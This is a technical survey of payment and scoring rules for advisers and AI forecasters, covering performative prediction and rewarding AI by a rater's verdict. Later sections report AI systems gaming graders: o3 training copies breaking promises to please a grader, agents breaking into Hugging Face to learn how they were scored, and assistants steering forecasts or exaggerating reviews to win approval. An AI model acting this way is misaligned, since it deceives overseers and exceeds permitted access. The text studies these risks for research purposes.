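Consulting several advisers with a stake in the decision can be expensive, even if the principal knows exactly what each of them wants. Boutilier points out that a trader in a market scoring rule may prefer not to correct the current forecast if they like the decision it would lead to. The principal may then have to subsidize every trader. The subsidy can be smaller if all the traders want the same thing, perhaps because they work in the same division of a company.

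*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies experts whose interests are private and may conflict. In its example, a city will spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus $100 million times the experts' average forecast of the chance of an extreme weather event within five years. One expert has ties to a construction company and gains from every dollar the city spends. Another owns property that would lose value if the city built barriers nearby.

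The city has $5 million to pay 20 experts. Under the payment rule Wüthrich and colleagues propose, an expert who forecasts 0.9 receives about $125,000 if the event happens and $50,000 if it doesn't. An expert who also gains $1 for every $1,000 the city spends will forecast six percentage points too high. One such expert raises spending by $300,000, and 20 raise it by $6 million. If ten experts gain from the spending and ten lose by the same amount, their lies cancel out, but the city can't count on that.

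No combination of payment rule and decision rule can eliminate this distortion unless the city ignores the experts. As with AI agents, a tiny lie barely reduces accuracy but brings a gain in proportion to its size. The city can't deduct these gains because it doesn't know what they are. It can reduce the distortion by paying more for accuracy, especially where the forecasts have the most influence on the decision. With total stakes and budget fixed, consulting more experts also reduces the distortion, but it gives each expert less reason to work carefully.

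Wüthrich and colleagues also show that a sharp cutoff makes the distortion worse. If the city builds a barrier only once the forecast reaches some level, then in the worst case even a very small stake can change the decision, however large the budget. Lovén and Tarkoma get perfect decisions from a sharp cutoff because their principal knows the size of the prize and can raise the cutoff to match. A principal who doesn't know how much the advisers stand to gain may do better to let the decision change gradually with their forecasts.

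The city can do better if the experts have no interests of their own and the danger is bribery. Suppose a construction company earns a profit of 5 per cent on whatever the city spends. If it promises one of the 20 experts $1 for every $1,000 of spending, it will have to pay at least $30,000, because the city always spends at least $30 million. The bribe raises spending by $300,000 and the company's profit by $15,000, so it isn't worth offering. A budget of $5 million is enough to prevent bribes with 20 experts. The same calculation gives $1 million with 100 experts and $100 million with one.

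This protection depends on the company paying in proportion to the spending. An expert who forecasts six points too high loses only about $150 in expected pay for accuracy. If the company could see the forecasts, it could pay an expert slightly more than that for a false one and still make almost $15,000. The city would therefore have to keep the individual forecasts secret, so that the company couldn't check whether the expert had given the forecast it paid for.

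## How does the payment affect how much is found out?

So far, every adviser has already had the information, so the company only had to pay for an honest report. Most advice takes research, and the earlier results give little guidance on how much the company must pay for that. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) point out in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* that those results would allow the company to offer a trillionth of its profit. An adviser who already knew the answer would have no reason to lie, but nobody would carry out a wind survey for so little.

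If the company could see what the research cost, it could reimburse the adviser and add a small share of the profit. But it often can't tell what the adviser could have found out, what that would have cost, or whether the adviser did any work. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the safest contract for a company that knows none of this gives a single adviser half of the gain.

### How large should the share be?

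In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the adviser can carry out one of several studies, or none, and the company then builds whichever project looks best. Each study has a cost, and its value is the amount it adds to the company's expected profit. In the ideal case, the adviser carries out the study with the highest value minus cost, and the company pays exactly what the study costs. The company's regret is how much less it keeps, after paying the adviser, than it would in the ideal case. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the contract with the smallest worst-case regret.

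Suppose the only possible study is a wind survey worth $100,000 to the company. The adviser gets a share of any profit above what the company would have expected without research, and carries out the survey if that share is worth more than the survey costs.

| Cost of the survey | Net gain in the ideal case | Regret with a 25% share | Regret with a 50% share | Regret with a 75% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
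| $0 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| $30,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

With a 25 per cent share, the worst case is a survey that costs slightly more than $25,000, because the adviser doesn't carry it out and the company misses a net gain of almost $75,000. With a 75 per cent share, the worst case is a free survey, because the company pays the adviser $75,000 for work that cost the adviser nothing. A half share limits the regret to $50,000 in both cases.

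The same limit holds when the adviser can choose among many studies. Let α be the adviser's share, and let the ideal study have value v and cost c. If the adviser picks another study with value w, it must pay the adviser at least as well. Even if that study is free, αw must be at least αv − c, so w is at least v − c/α. The company keeps (1 − α)w, and its regret is therefore at most

v − c − (1 − α)(v − c/α).

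As c rises from zero to αv, this changes linearly from αv to (1 − α)v. If c is above αv, the adviser may do nothing, but the company then misses only v − c, which is less than (1 − α)v. The regret therefore can't exceed the larger of αv and (1 − α)v, which is smallest when α is one half.

No other payment formula has a lower worst case. If the study is free, the company can't pay more than v/2 on average without exceeding the limit. If the study costs just under v/2, the adviser must expect at least v/2 for doing it, or the company will miss a net gain of more than v/2. The company can't tell these cases apart, so it must pay v/2 on average in both, however the possible profits are spread out. As with the steady project and the gamble earlier, this is possible only if the payment rises in a straight line with the company's utility.

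In principle, the company could do better by selling the adviser the whole project for a fixed fee. The adviser would then bear all the costs and collect all the profit, so they would choose the ideal study. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule this out by requiring that an adviser who learns nothing doesn't lose money on average. In the model in *Buying Opinions* (2022), a principal can achieve the ideal outcome with a risk-neutral adviser if the adviser can face large enough penalties, or if the research is modest or cheap enough.

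Even under the half-share contract, the adviser owes the company money if the project does worse than the company would have expected without research. So the contract doesn't suit an adviser who can't pay, unless the company can always drop a bad project without a loss.

### Why a plain percentage?

Unlike a plain percentage, the share price list from an earlier section rewards an accurate forecast. But that reward can lead the adviser to do useless research. Suppose solar has a 0.7 chance of success and wind has a 0.4 chance. A study that would show whether solar's chance is really 0.5 or 0.9 is useless, because the company would build solar either way. A study with a one-in-ten chance of showing that wind's chance is 0.9 could be useful, because that result would make the company switch to wind.

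Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, an honest adviser's expected pay is the square of the chosen project's chance of success. The first study raises that expected pay by 0.04 and the second by 0.032, although only the second helps the company. A plain percentage pays nothing extra for the first study. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a plain percentage is the only kind of contract that rewards the best recommendation without ever making the adviser prefer research that can't affect the decision.

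### Several advisers with unknown costs

With n advisers, the contract that minimises worst-case regret gives each 1/(n + 1) of the gain. Two advisers get a third each, and the company keeps a third. With nine advisers, the company keeps only a tenth. Any of the nine might be the only one who can learn something useful, so each needs a share large enough to pay for a study, and the company has to pay the other eight as well.

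The guarantee also assumes that the advisers coordinate well. If two studies are useful only together, and each adviser expects the other to do nothing, neither will start.

The company can keep more of the gain if it knows something about its advisers. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the case where all the advisers can carry out the same studies at the same cost and every finding is either essential or redundant. With three such advisers, the best contract gives them 6/17, 3/17 and 2/17 of the gain. The company keeps the remaining 6/17, about 35 per cent, instead of a quarter.

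Identical advisers get different shares because a project that needs three studies costs three times as much to research as a project that needs one. If each study costs slightly more than 2/17 of the gain, the third adviser won't take part, but all three studies together would have cost over 6/17. The company therefore misses at most 11/17 of the gain, the same fraction it gives away when the research is free. A larger share for the third adviser would reduce a loss that is already no worse than the others.

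### When the company knows of one study

These contracts are expensive because the company knows so little. Carroll asked in 2015 what a principal can guarantee itself if it knows only some of the things an agent could do. A linear contract, which pays a fixed percentage, is again best, according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026). Carroll took the same worst-case approach to information acquisition in a 2019 paper.

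Suppose the company knows that the adviser could carry out a $4,000 survey worth $100,000. A 5 per cent share would more than cover the cost. But the adviser might also be able to do a free desk study worth $21,000, which would bring the adviser $1,050, compared with $1,000 from the survey after costs. The company would then keep less than $20,000. With a 20 per cent share, it is certain to keep at least

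0.8 × ($100,000 − $4,000 ÷ 0.2) = $64,000

on average, whatever other studies the adviser could choose. No other percentage guarantees as much. Percentages also appear in less pessimistic models. Clark and Reggiani (2021), in *Contracts for acquiring information*, show that every efficient contract in their model includes a fraction of the output, together with adjustments for the state of the world and for limits on what the adviser can be made to pay.

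### Scoring rules that reward research

If the principal will see the outcome whatever it decides, it can pay for accuracy without worrying that the adviser will steer the decision. It can then choose the proper scoring rule that gives the adviser the strongest reason to do research. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the rule under which research adds most to the adviser's expected pay. They limit every payment to between 0 and 1, because the principal could otherwise strengthen the incentive under any rule by scaling up the payments.

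In an example from *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026), an analyst gives a project a 1/2 chance of success, and research would move that to 3/4 or 1/4. Under a quadratic rule that pays 1 minus the squared error, the analyst's expected payment is 0.75 without research and 0.8125 with it. Under the zero-one score, which pays 1 if the outcome the analyst called more likely occurs, it is 0.5 without research and 0.75 with it. If the largest possible payment is $10,000, the analyst will spend up to $625 on research under the quadratic rule and $2,500 under the zero-one score. For a weaker study that moves the chance to 0.55 or 0.45, the limits are $25 and $500.

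The curve G from the first section explains the difference. Research moves the adviser's belief, and the adviser's gain is the average height of the curve at the new beliefs minus its height at the old one. The quadratic curve hardly rises over a short distance. Li and colleagues prove that the best curve is a V with its corner at the initial belief.

The principal needs to know the initial probability to build this rule, but not what the research might show. If a project has a 0.8 chance of success, the principal can offer the adviser a choice of two bets, one paying $1 if the project fails and the other paying 25 cents if it succeeds. Both bets are worth 20 cents to an adviser who has learned nothing, so only research makes one better than the other. The principal learns from the adviser's choice only whether the chance is above or below 0.8, but can add a very small quadratic score to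 get the exact number.

When the research is weak, a principal who doesn't know the initial probability can't do nearly as well as one who does. Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule gives such a principal a guarantee within a constant factor of the best possible. Chen and Yu's *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (2021) gives a further reason to use familiar rules. In their model, the principal knows only a set of possible studies and limits the average payment rather than every payment. If the adviser can keep gathering data, the curve has to reward small improvements wherever the adviser's belief is, and a curve with a single corner can't do that. Chen and Yu find that the quadratic rule is best for a broad class of large-sample estimates, and the logarithmic rule is best for an adviser who learns about a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly.

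The economist Kent Osband studied gradual research much earlier, in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989). In his model, every extra unit of precision costs the forecaster the same amount, and the planner can't verify the cost or the precision. The planner wants to minimise the sum of its payments and its losses from bad forecasts. Osband found that competition between forecasters tends to help much more than contracts that lead forecasters to reveal how skilled they are.

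When an adviser researches several questions, averaging separate scores for each answer can lose most of the incentive. Li and colleagues apply their theory to students who grade one another's work. If reading an assignment carefully reveals only one unusual mistake out of ten possible mistakes, nine of the ten scores hardly reward the student for reading it. Letting students choose which judgement counts provides at least an eighth of the best possible incentive, however many questions there are.

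Risk aversion complicates these comparisons. Unlike the quadratic rule, the zero-one score keeps even a very risk-averse analyst honest. But as the analyst becomes more risk-averse, the amount they would spend on research first rises slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.26 in Liu and Saona's example, and then falls towards zero.

A principal who must pay before the true outcome is known can base the payment on early evidence, such as a new product's first sales figures. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, proves that such payments can still motivate any feasible research if enough observations of the evidence would reveal how likely each outcome is. The cost can grow without limit as the evidence gets noisier.

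If the energy company built the project with the best forecast and scored only that forecast, the adviser could again gain under any of these scoring rules by steering the company towards a predictable failure. The company could use these rules for a forecast that it can check either way, but to choose a project it still needs a share, a lottery or a rival adviser.

### When good advice leads to less checking

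The person who receives the advice may also do research before deciding, as when a doctor orders more tests after seeing an AI's assessment. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a decision maker who receives free, accurate advice, interprets it perfectly, and then chooses how much further checking is worth its cost. They measure the quality of the final decision by its expected benefit, without subtracting the cost of checking.

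Advice never makes the average decision worse if there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, but it can if there are three. In one example, 10 per cent of patients have a severe condition and gain 3 from a treatment, and 30 per cent have a mild condition and gain 1. The treatment harms the other 60 per cent, who lose 3. An AI identifies every severe case correctly but can't tell the other two groups apart.

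| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases treated | 86% | 100% |
| Mild cases treated | 44% | 0% |
| Patients harmed by treatment | 1% of those at risk | 0% |
| Average benefit to patients | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Average cost of checking | 0.244 | 0 |
| Benefit minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the AI, the doctor tests patients mainly because some might be severely ill, and the tests also find many of the mild cases. Once the AI has picked out the severe cases, testing the rest is no longer worth the doctor's effort. A test that fully separated the mild cases from those the treatment would harm would bring an average benefit of 0.33 but require effort equivalent to 0.64. The doctor therefore neither tests nor treats the remaining patients, and the average benefit to patients falls by 17.6 per cent.

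Whether this is bad depends on who bears the cost of checking. If testing uses hospital money that could help other patients, the AI has made things better overall. If checking mainly takes the doctor's own effort, the doctor gains and the patients lose. Chen, Lin and Huang also construct a case with a different cost of checking, in which advice lowers both the benefit and the benefit minus the cost.

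Advice can also redirect checking instead of stopping it. In another example, a triage nurse sorts patients into three urgent categories and one routine category. Advice that makes the routine category look more likely leads the nurse to focus more on it and less on telling the urgent cases apart. The quality of decisions falls by only about 0.6 per cent, and this can't happen if all mistakes are equally serious or there are only three categories.

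Their general test resembles the one for scoring rules. It uses a curve that shows, for each belief the decision maker might start from, the quality of the decision after the checking they would choose. Advice can never lower average quality if the curve is convex, but some advice will if it isn't. In that case, making the advice more informative can first lower quality and then raise it, and making it easier to understand can also lower quality.

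An AI that earned a share of the patients' benefit, and could predict the doctor's reaction, would earn more by not identifying the severe cases, because the average benefit would then be 0.364 instead of 0.300. An AI paid for accurate diagnoses would identify them, and the doctor would stop testing. Chen, Lin and Huang therefore recommend that organisations record how much checking people do after receiving advice, as well as what they decide.

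The doctor in this model stops checking for sensible reasons, but real people may also trust advice too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to say they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid to be accurate.

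## Would a trained AI system behave like the adviser in the theory?

The adviser in the theorems foresees how each possible report would change the company's decision and picks the report with the highest expected score. A human consultant might reason this way, but an AI system's behaviour depends on its training. Two training methods that use the same scoring rule can lead to different reports, because one rewards the system for influencing what it predicts and the other does not.

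Steering a decision is one case of a wider problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. This can happen even when no one is choosing between projects.

### When a forecast changes its own outcome

Suppose the company has already settled on solar and publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of profit. A confident forecast attracts customers, so if the AI reports p, the true chance becomes 0.525 + 0.25p. The only accurate report is 0.7, which makes the true chance 0.7 as well. Such a report is called a fixed point. Under the Brier score, it isn't the report that pays best:

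| Reported chance of profit | True chance after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.58 |

A report above 0.7 makes a profit more likely and therefore easier to predict. Up to 0.8, each increase in the report gains the AI more from this predictability than it loses in accuracy. The company might welcome the extra customers. But if the accurate report were 0.3 and the AI had the same influence, it would score best by reporting 0.2, which would lower the chance of profit to 0.275. The score rewards the AI for pushing the chance of profit towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, even when the company wants the opposite.

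*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is the normal case. It proves that if the link between forecasts and outcomes is smooth and drawn at random, the probability that an accurate report is also the best one is zero, leaving aside reports that call some outcome impossible. For a yes/no outcome under the Brier score, the exceptions are an accurate report of exactly one half and an accurate report at a point where small changes in the forecast don't affect the outcome.

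In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate once readers had reacted. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent each earn 0.82, but the AI can earn 0.892 by calling a run certain, which makes the true chance 94.6 per cent. If it had given the accurate forecast of 10 per cent instead, the bank would probably have survived.

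### How large the error can be

The slope of the curve G, which gives the expected pay for honesty, measures how much the AI gains from making an outcome more likely. The curvature measures how heavily the rule penalizes inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the error in the best report is at most

influence × slope of G ÷ curvature of G,

where influence is how much the true chance moves for each unit of change in the forecast. For a yes/no forecast under the Brier score, this equals the influence times the report's distance from one half. In the solar example it is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, exactly the error in a report of 0.8. Since no report is further than 0.5 from one half, the error can never exceed half the influence.

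For yes/no forecasts, a principal can make the error as small as it likes by using a curve that bends sharply compared with its slope. An exponential curve does this, but it makes the penalties very uneven. To keep the error in the solar example below one percentage point, the penalty for a small misreport has to be about 65 times as large near two-thirds as near one half. For a tenth of a point, the ratio is more than a billion billion. An AI trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has similarly uneven penalties. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

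They also simulated forecasters that maximize the Brier score. With two outcomes, the largest errors matched the theoretical limit until the forecast's influence on the outcome reached 0.5, then shrank, because a very influential forecast largely makes itself true. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated links between forecast and outcome, the distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The theoretical limit was usually much higher. The simulated forecasters optimized their scores perfectly, so these figures are weak evidence about the errors of real AI systems.

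### Two ways to train on the same score

One way to train the AI is to let it make a forecast, wait for the outcome, and adjust the forecast towards what would have scored better, ignoring the forecast's own effect on the outcome. If the AI reports 0.8 for solar, profits occur 72.5 per cent of the time, so on average the adjustments lower the forecast towards 0.725. At 0.725, the true chance is about 0.706, so the forecast keeps falling until both reach 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such training leads to accurate forecasts. Prediction markets with many small traders also end up close to a fixed point, where the forecast equals the true chance that results from it.

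The other way is to try different forecasts and reinforce those that earn more. Reports of 0.8 earn 0.59 on average and reports of 0.7 earn 0.58, so the AI ends up reporting 0.8. It doesn't need to understand why 0.8 earns more. Policy gradients and Q-learning, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, work this way.

Developers usually train large language models first to predict the next word in existing text, which the predictions can't change, and then use reinforcement learning to reward whole answers. If the reward depends on how someone reacts to an answer, this second stage can teach the model to influence that reaction.

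Training that ignores the AI's influence doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the bank example, a forecast that starts above 60 per cent will drift up to 90, and one that starts below 60 will drift down to 10. Both final forecasts are accurate, but one is much worse for the bank.

A similar accident can happen when the company chooses between projects. Suppose solar has a 0.5 chance of profit and wind has 0.25, but the untrained AI happens to forecast 0.2 for solar. The company builds wind, so training never corrects the solar forecast. The company ends up with the worse project even though nothing rewarded the AI for misleading it.

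### Four routes to steering

In the experiments on competing forecasters described earlier, the training rewarded influence over the principal's choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* also lists four ways an AI could learn to steer outcomes without such training.

The AI might compare the scores it expects from several possible forecasts before it gives one. This kind of search comes closest to what the adviser in the theory does.

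Selection can produce the same behaviour without any planning. Suppose a developer trains twenty forecasters by the method that ignores influence and keeps the one with the best record. If one happens to understate the chances that unpredictable projects will succeed, its clients will choose predictable ones, so its record will look better than the others'. Customers who switch to the forecaster with the best record create the same pressure. So does a developer who tries many training settings and keeps the one that produces the highest total score.

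An AI might also generalize badly from historical data. A system that has learned to describe the world accurately and one that has learned to get high scores make the same forecasts about past events, but their forecasts may differ once people start acting on them. Finally, developers might build powerful systems by some process other than gradual adjustment of this kind. Hudson's experiments don't test any of these possibilities, so it is still unclear how likely they are.

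### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Competition between two advisers removes the reward for steering, but a principal with only one AI can use another method. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose scoring an oracle, an AI that just answers questions, only when its answer couldn't have influenced anyone. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle's reward is zero.

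The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for unread answers but not for published ones. For example, if a company would have earned 20 without a published forecast, the network forecast 20, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 26.

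A newspaper asking about a bank run may want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A company choosing between projects has to decide without the AI's advice whenever the answer is hidden. If it tosses a coin on those occasions, an ordinary Brier score gives the AI a reason to be honest about both projects, because the forecast can't affect the toss. The company can still choose the better project whenever it reads the answer. But it has to build a randomly chosen project now and then, and if it rarely does so, training will be slow, because the AI learns only from those occasions.

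Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about medicine. An oracle's opinion of a new treatment is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. The users also must not ask a second oracle the same question on those occasions, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people act on the second's answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to confirm that the oracle no longer has an incentive to influence the real world, since nothing that happens there affects its reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which answers go unread only inside the model the AI uses for planning, so users can still read every real answer. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to a model of yes/no forecasts and constructs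 a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

### Paying for accuracy alone

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response can remove one kind of performative prediction. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast says cases will probably be high, and distancing always keeps cases low, no single forecast can be right. A forecast that cases will be high without distancing and low with it is correct whatever the policymakers do.

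But as in the intensive care example, the forecaster can still gain by influencing which forecast gets tested against an outcome. To prove their earlier theorem that ordinary scoring rules can't work for every decision rule, Boeken and colleagues imagine a principal who takes the more predictable action only after a slightly false report. Suppose wind has a 0.9 chance of profit and solar has 0.5, but the company will build wind only if the AI reports at least 0.95 for it. If the AI reports honestly, the company builds solar and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.5. The AI can raise that to 0.815 by reporting 0.95 for wind, which leads the company to build wind instead. The theorem also covers companies that choose by lottery, unless they adjust the payments.

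Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to pay only for accuracy. On the version of the Brier score whose best value is zero, an AI that reports f when the true chance is q expects to lose

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the AI's error and the second is the project's own unpredictability. The company can estimate the second part and refund it, provided it observes at least two outcomes for each action it takes. If it builds two similar solar farms after a forecast of f, the AI's penalty is

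(1 − f)² if both make a profit,

f² if both make a loss, and

−f(1 − f), a small reward, if one does each.

This averages exactly (f − q)². An honest AI's expected penalty is zero whichever project the company builds, so it gains nothing by claiming that solar's chance is only 0.2. But the false claim also carries no expected penalty if the company then builds wind and the wind forecast is accurate.

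If the company makes many such decisions by a lottery that includes every project, only an AI that is honest about all of them has an expected penalty of zero. This method doesn't require the company to know the exact odds, as dividing the score by the odds does, but it does require the outcomes to be independent. If the two solar farms share the same weather and always succeed or fail together, the penalty becomes an ordinary Brier score again, and the AI can lower it by steering the decision. The method is therefore better suited to a hospital treating many similar patients than to a board replacing one chief executive.

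### Do current models pursue their scores?

A payment scheme can influence an AI's reports directly through training, or through what it has learned about how people or programs will grade it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

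Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They used training documents because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may recognize the test and adapt its behaviour.

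The models were copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late copy broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding tests in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, later copies also followed the grader's preferences more often.

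Another experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model aim for a high score, but the o3 copies were not the finished product. Højmark and colleagues also note that the same model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that aims for high scores for their own sake from one that does so for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

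An incident in July 2026 suggests that some models will go to great lengths to find out how their work is graded. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced this behaviour.

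The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They worked hard to evade a check that it didn't carry out. This matters for payment schemes because the theorems assume that the adviser knows how it will be paid. An AI that pursues its score but expects a different formula may not respond to the incentives of a carefully designed rule, even if developers trained it on that rule.

In these two studies the models tried to satisfy or deceive a grader, but neither study tested whether a model would lie about one option to get someone to choose another that was easier to predict. To do that, a model would have to pursue its score, foresee how its forecast would affect the choice, and recognize that nobody would check the forecast for the rejected option. Researchers could test for this with Højmark and colleagues' method. They could teach one copy of a model that the grader checks only the forecast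 for the chosen option and another copy that it checks the forecasts for every option, then compare what the two copies say about the rejected options.

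## What does the theory imply for rewarding an AI by its rater's verdict?

Developers often train AI systems on a rater's verdict about the systems' work. The rater may be a person or another model, and may need help if the work is hard to judge. Suppose a software company has to decide whether to accept a piece of code. An AI assistant writes a review of the code. The rater reads the review and accepts or rejects the code, and the assistant's developers then reward it.

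In the theory's terms, the assistant is the adviser, the rater's verdict is the action, and the ground truth about whether the code works is the outcome. The papers on decision scoring rules don't analyse this case, so the code-review examples are applications of their theorems, not published results. Like the theorems, the examples assume that the assistant pursues its reward.

Code review differs from the choice between solar and wind because code can be tested even if the rater declines it, whereas a wind farm that nobody builds never makes a profit or a loss. If the developers have hidden tests, they can check the assistant's claims whatever the rater decides, so they could catch an assistant that gets good code declined by calling it broken.

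*Beyond Self-Resolution* uses the term action-neutrality for the condition that the assistant's report must not change the probabilities of the answer that determines its reward. When this condition holds, an ordinary proper scoring rule works, and developers can score a recommendation that the rater ignored. If the assistant recommends declining the code, but the rater accepts it and the code fails, the assistant still gets credit for good advice.

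An assistant scored on its own recommendation has no incentive to manipulate the rater, but it also has no incentive to write a review the rater can understand, because a one-word recommendation could earn full marks. Developers who want the rater to be better informed therefore have to reward the assistant for something the rater says or does. What they choose to reward affects what the assistant has an incentive to make the rater believe.

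### Rewarding approval

The simplest reward is the rater's approval of the review. Suppose the rater gives a careful, honest review 6 out of 10 and an overconfident one 8, or 0 if the rater notices the exaggeration. If the rater notices with probability d, the overconfident review earns 8 × (1 − d) on average. The careful, honest review earns more only if d is above one quarter.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the code works. The assistant's only incentive to be honest comes from the rater's ability to notice dishonesty. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) warned in *AI safety via debate* that asking people to judge an AI's behaviour can fail if the task is too complicated for them to judge directly. In the example, d is close to zero for such a rater, so the assistant does best by exaggerating.

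Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, state the general condition. They borrow it from the economics of crime, where a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the risk of punishment. Honesty pays if

chance of an audit × penalty for being caught > gain from misleading.

In the example, this is d × 8 > 2.

Larger penalties for misleading answers may not make the assistant more honest if the auditor also responds to incentives. Suppose the auditor earns 1 for catching a misleading answer, loses 0.1 for every audit, and loses another 0.2 if the audited answer is honest. Auditing is then worthwhile only if fewer than 75 per cent of answers are honest. In the equilibrium of Agarwal and colleagues' model, the assistant is honest 75 per cent of the time, and the auditor checks a quarter of the answers. If the developers double the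 assistant's penalty, the auditor checks only an eighth of the answers and the assistant is no more honest. To make it more honest, the developers would have to reduce the auditor's deduction for each audit or increase its reward for each catch. Training doesn't necessarily settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards while both models learn.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

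If the developers know whether the code works, they can reward the assistant whenever the rater's verdict is correct. This amounts to giving the assistant a share in the rater's accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer's results on shares imply that the assistant's expected reward is then higher when the rater reaches the verdict that is more likely to be correct.

The company may want something else. Suppose it gains 1 from accepting code that works, loses 9 from accepting code that doesn't, and gets 0 from declining. The break-even formula that Lovén and Tarkoma use says that it should accept only if the chance that the code works is at least

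9 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.9.

If the assistant estimates the chance at 0.7, it has an incentive to get the rater to accept, because that verdict has a 70 per cent chance of being correct. But the company would lose 2 on average by accepting, so it should decline.

The two disagree whenever the assistant's belief is between 0.5 and 0.9. If all beliefs are equally common and the assistant always gets the verdict it wants, the company loses 0.75 on average per piece of code. With the right verdicts, it would gain 0.05.

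A rater who understands the stakes will decline code with a 0.7 chance of working, so the assistant has a reason to make the rater overconfident. The assistant's reward is the same whether the rater's estimate ends up at 0.9 or 0.99, as long as the rater accepts. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, explain that scoring a choice between two options is equivalent to scoring a probability only by which side of a threshold it falls on. They also warn against using one scoring rule to motivate people and another to evaluate them, because the same choice then has two meanings. Here, a rater who declines believes the chance is below 0.9, but the assistant's reward treats declining as a claim that the chance is below 0.5.

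The developers can correct the threshold by rewarding the assistant nine times as much for a correct rejection as for a correct acceptance. If the assistant puts the chance at 0.7, its expected reward is then 0.7 if the rater accepts and 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 if the rater declines, so the verdict that is better for the company also gives the assistant the higher expected reward. The assistant still gains nothing by telling the rater whether the chance is 0.7 or 0.2. Another company that would lose only 1 from a mistake should accept at 0.7 and decline at 0.2, so it couldn't rely on the review.

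### Scoring the rater's stated probability

The developers can instead ask the rater how likely the code is to work, and reward the assistant with a proper score on the answer. Suppose the assistant's loss is the squared error in the rater's stated probability. If the assistant thinks the code has a 0.7 probability of working, its expected loss is 0.21 if the rater says 0.7, and 0.294 if the rater says 0.99. The assistant therefore has an incentive to make the rater's probability match its own.

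Here is what happens at different stated probabilities if the assistant believes 0.7 and the rater accepts code at 0.9 or above:

| Rater's stated probability | Verdict | Chance that the verdict is correct | Company's expected gain | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Decline | 0.3 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | Decline | 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.90 | Accept | 0.7 | −2 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | Accept | 0.7 | −2 | 0.294 |

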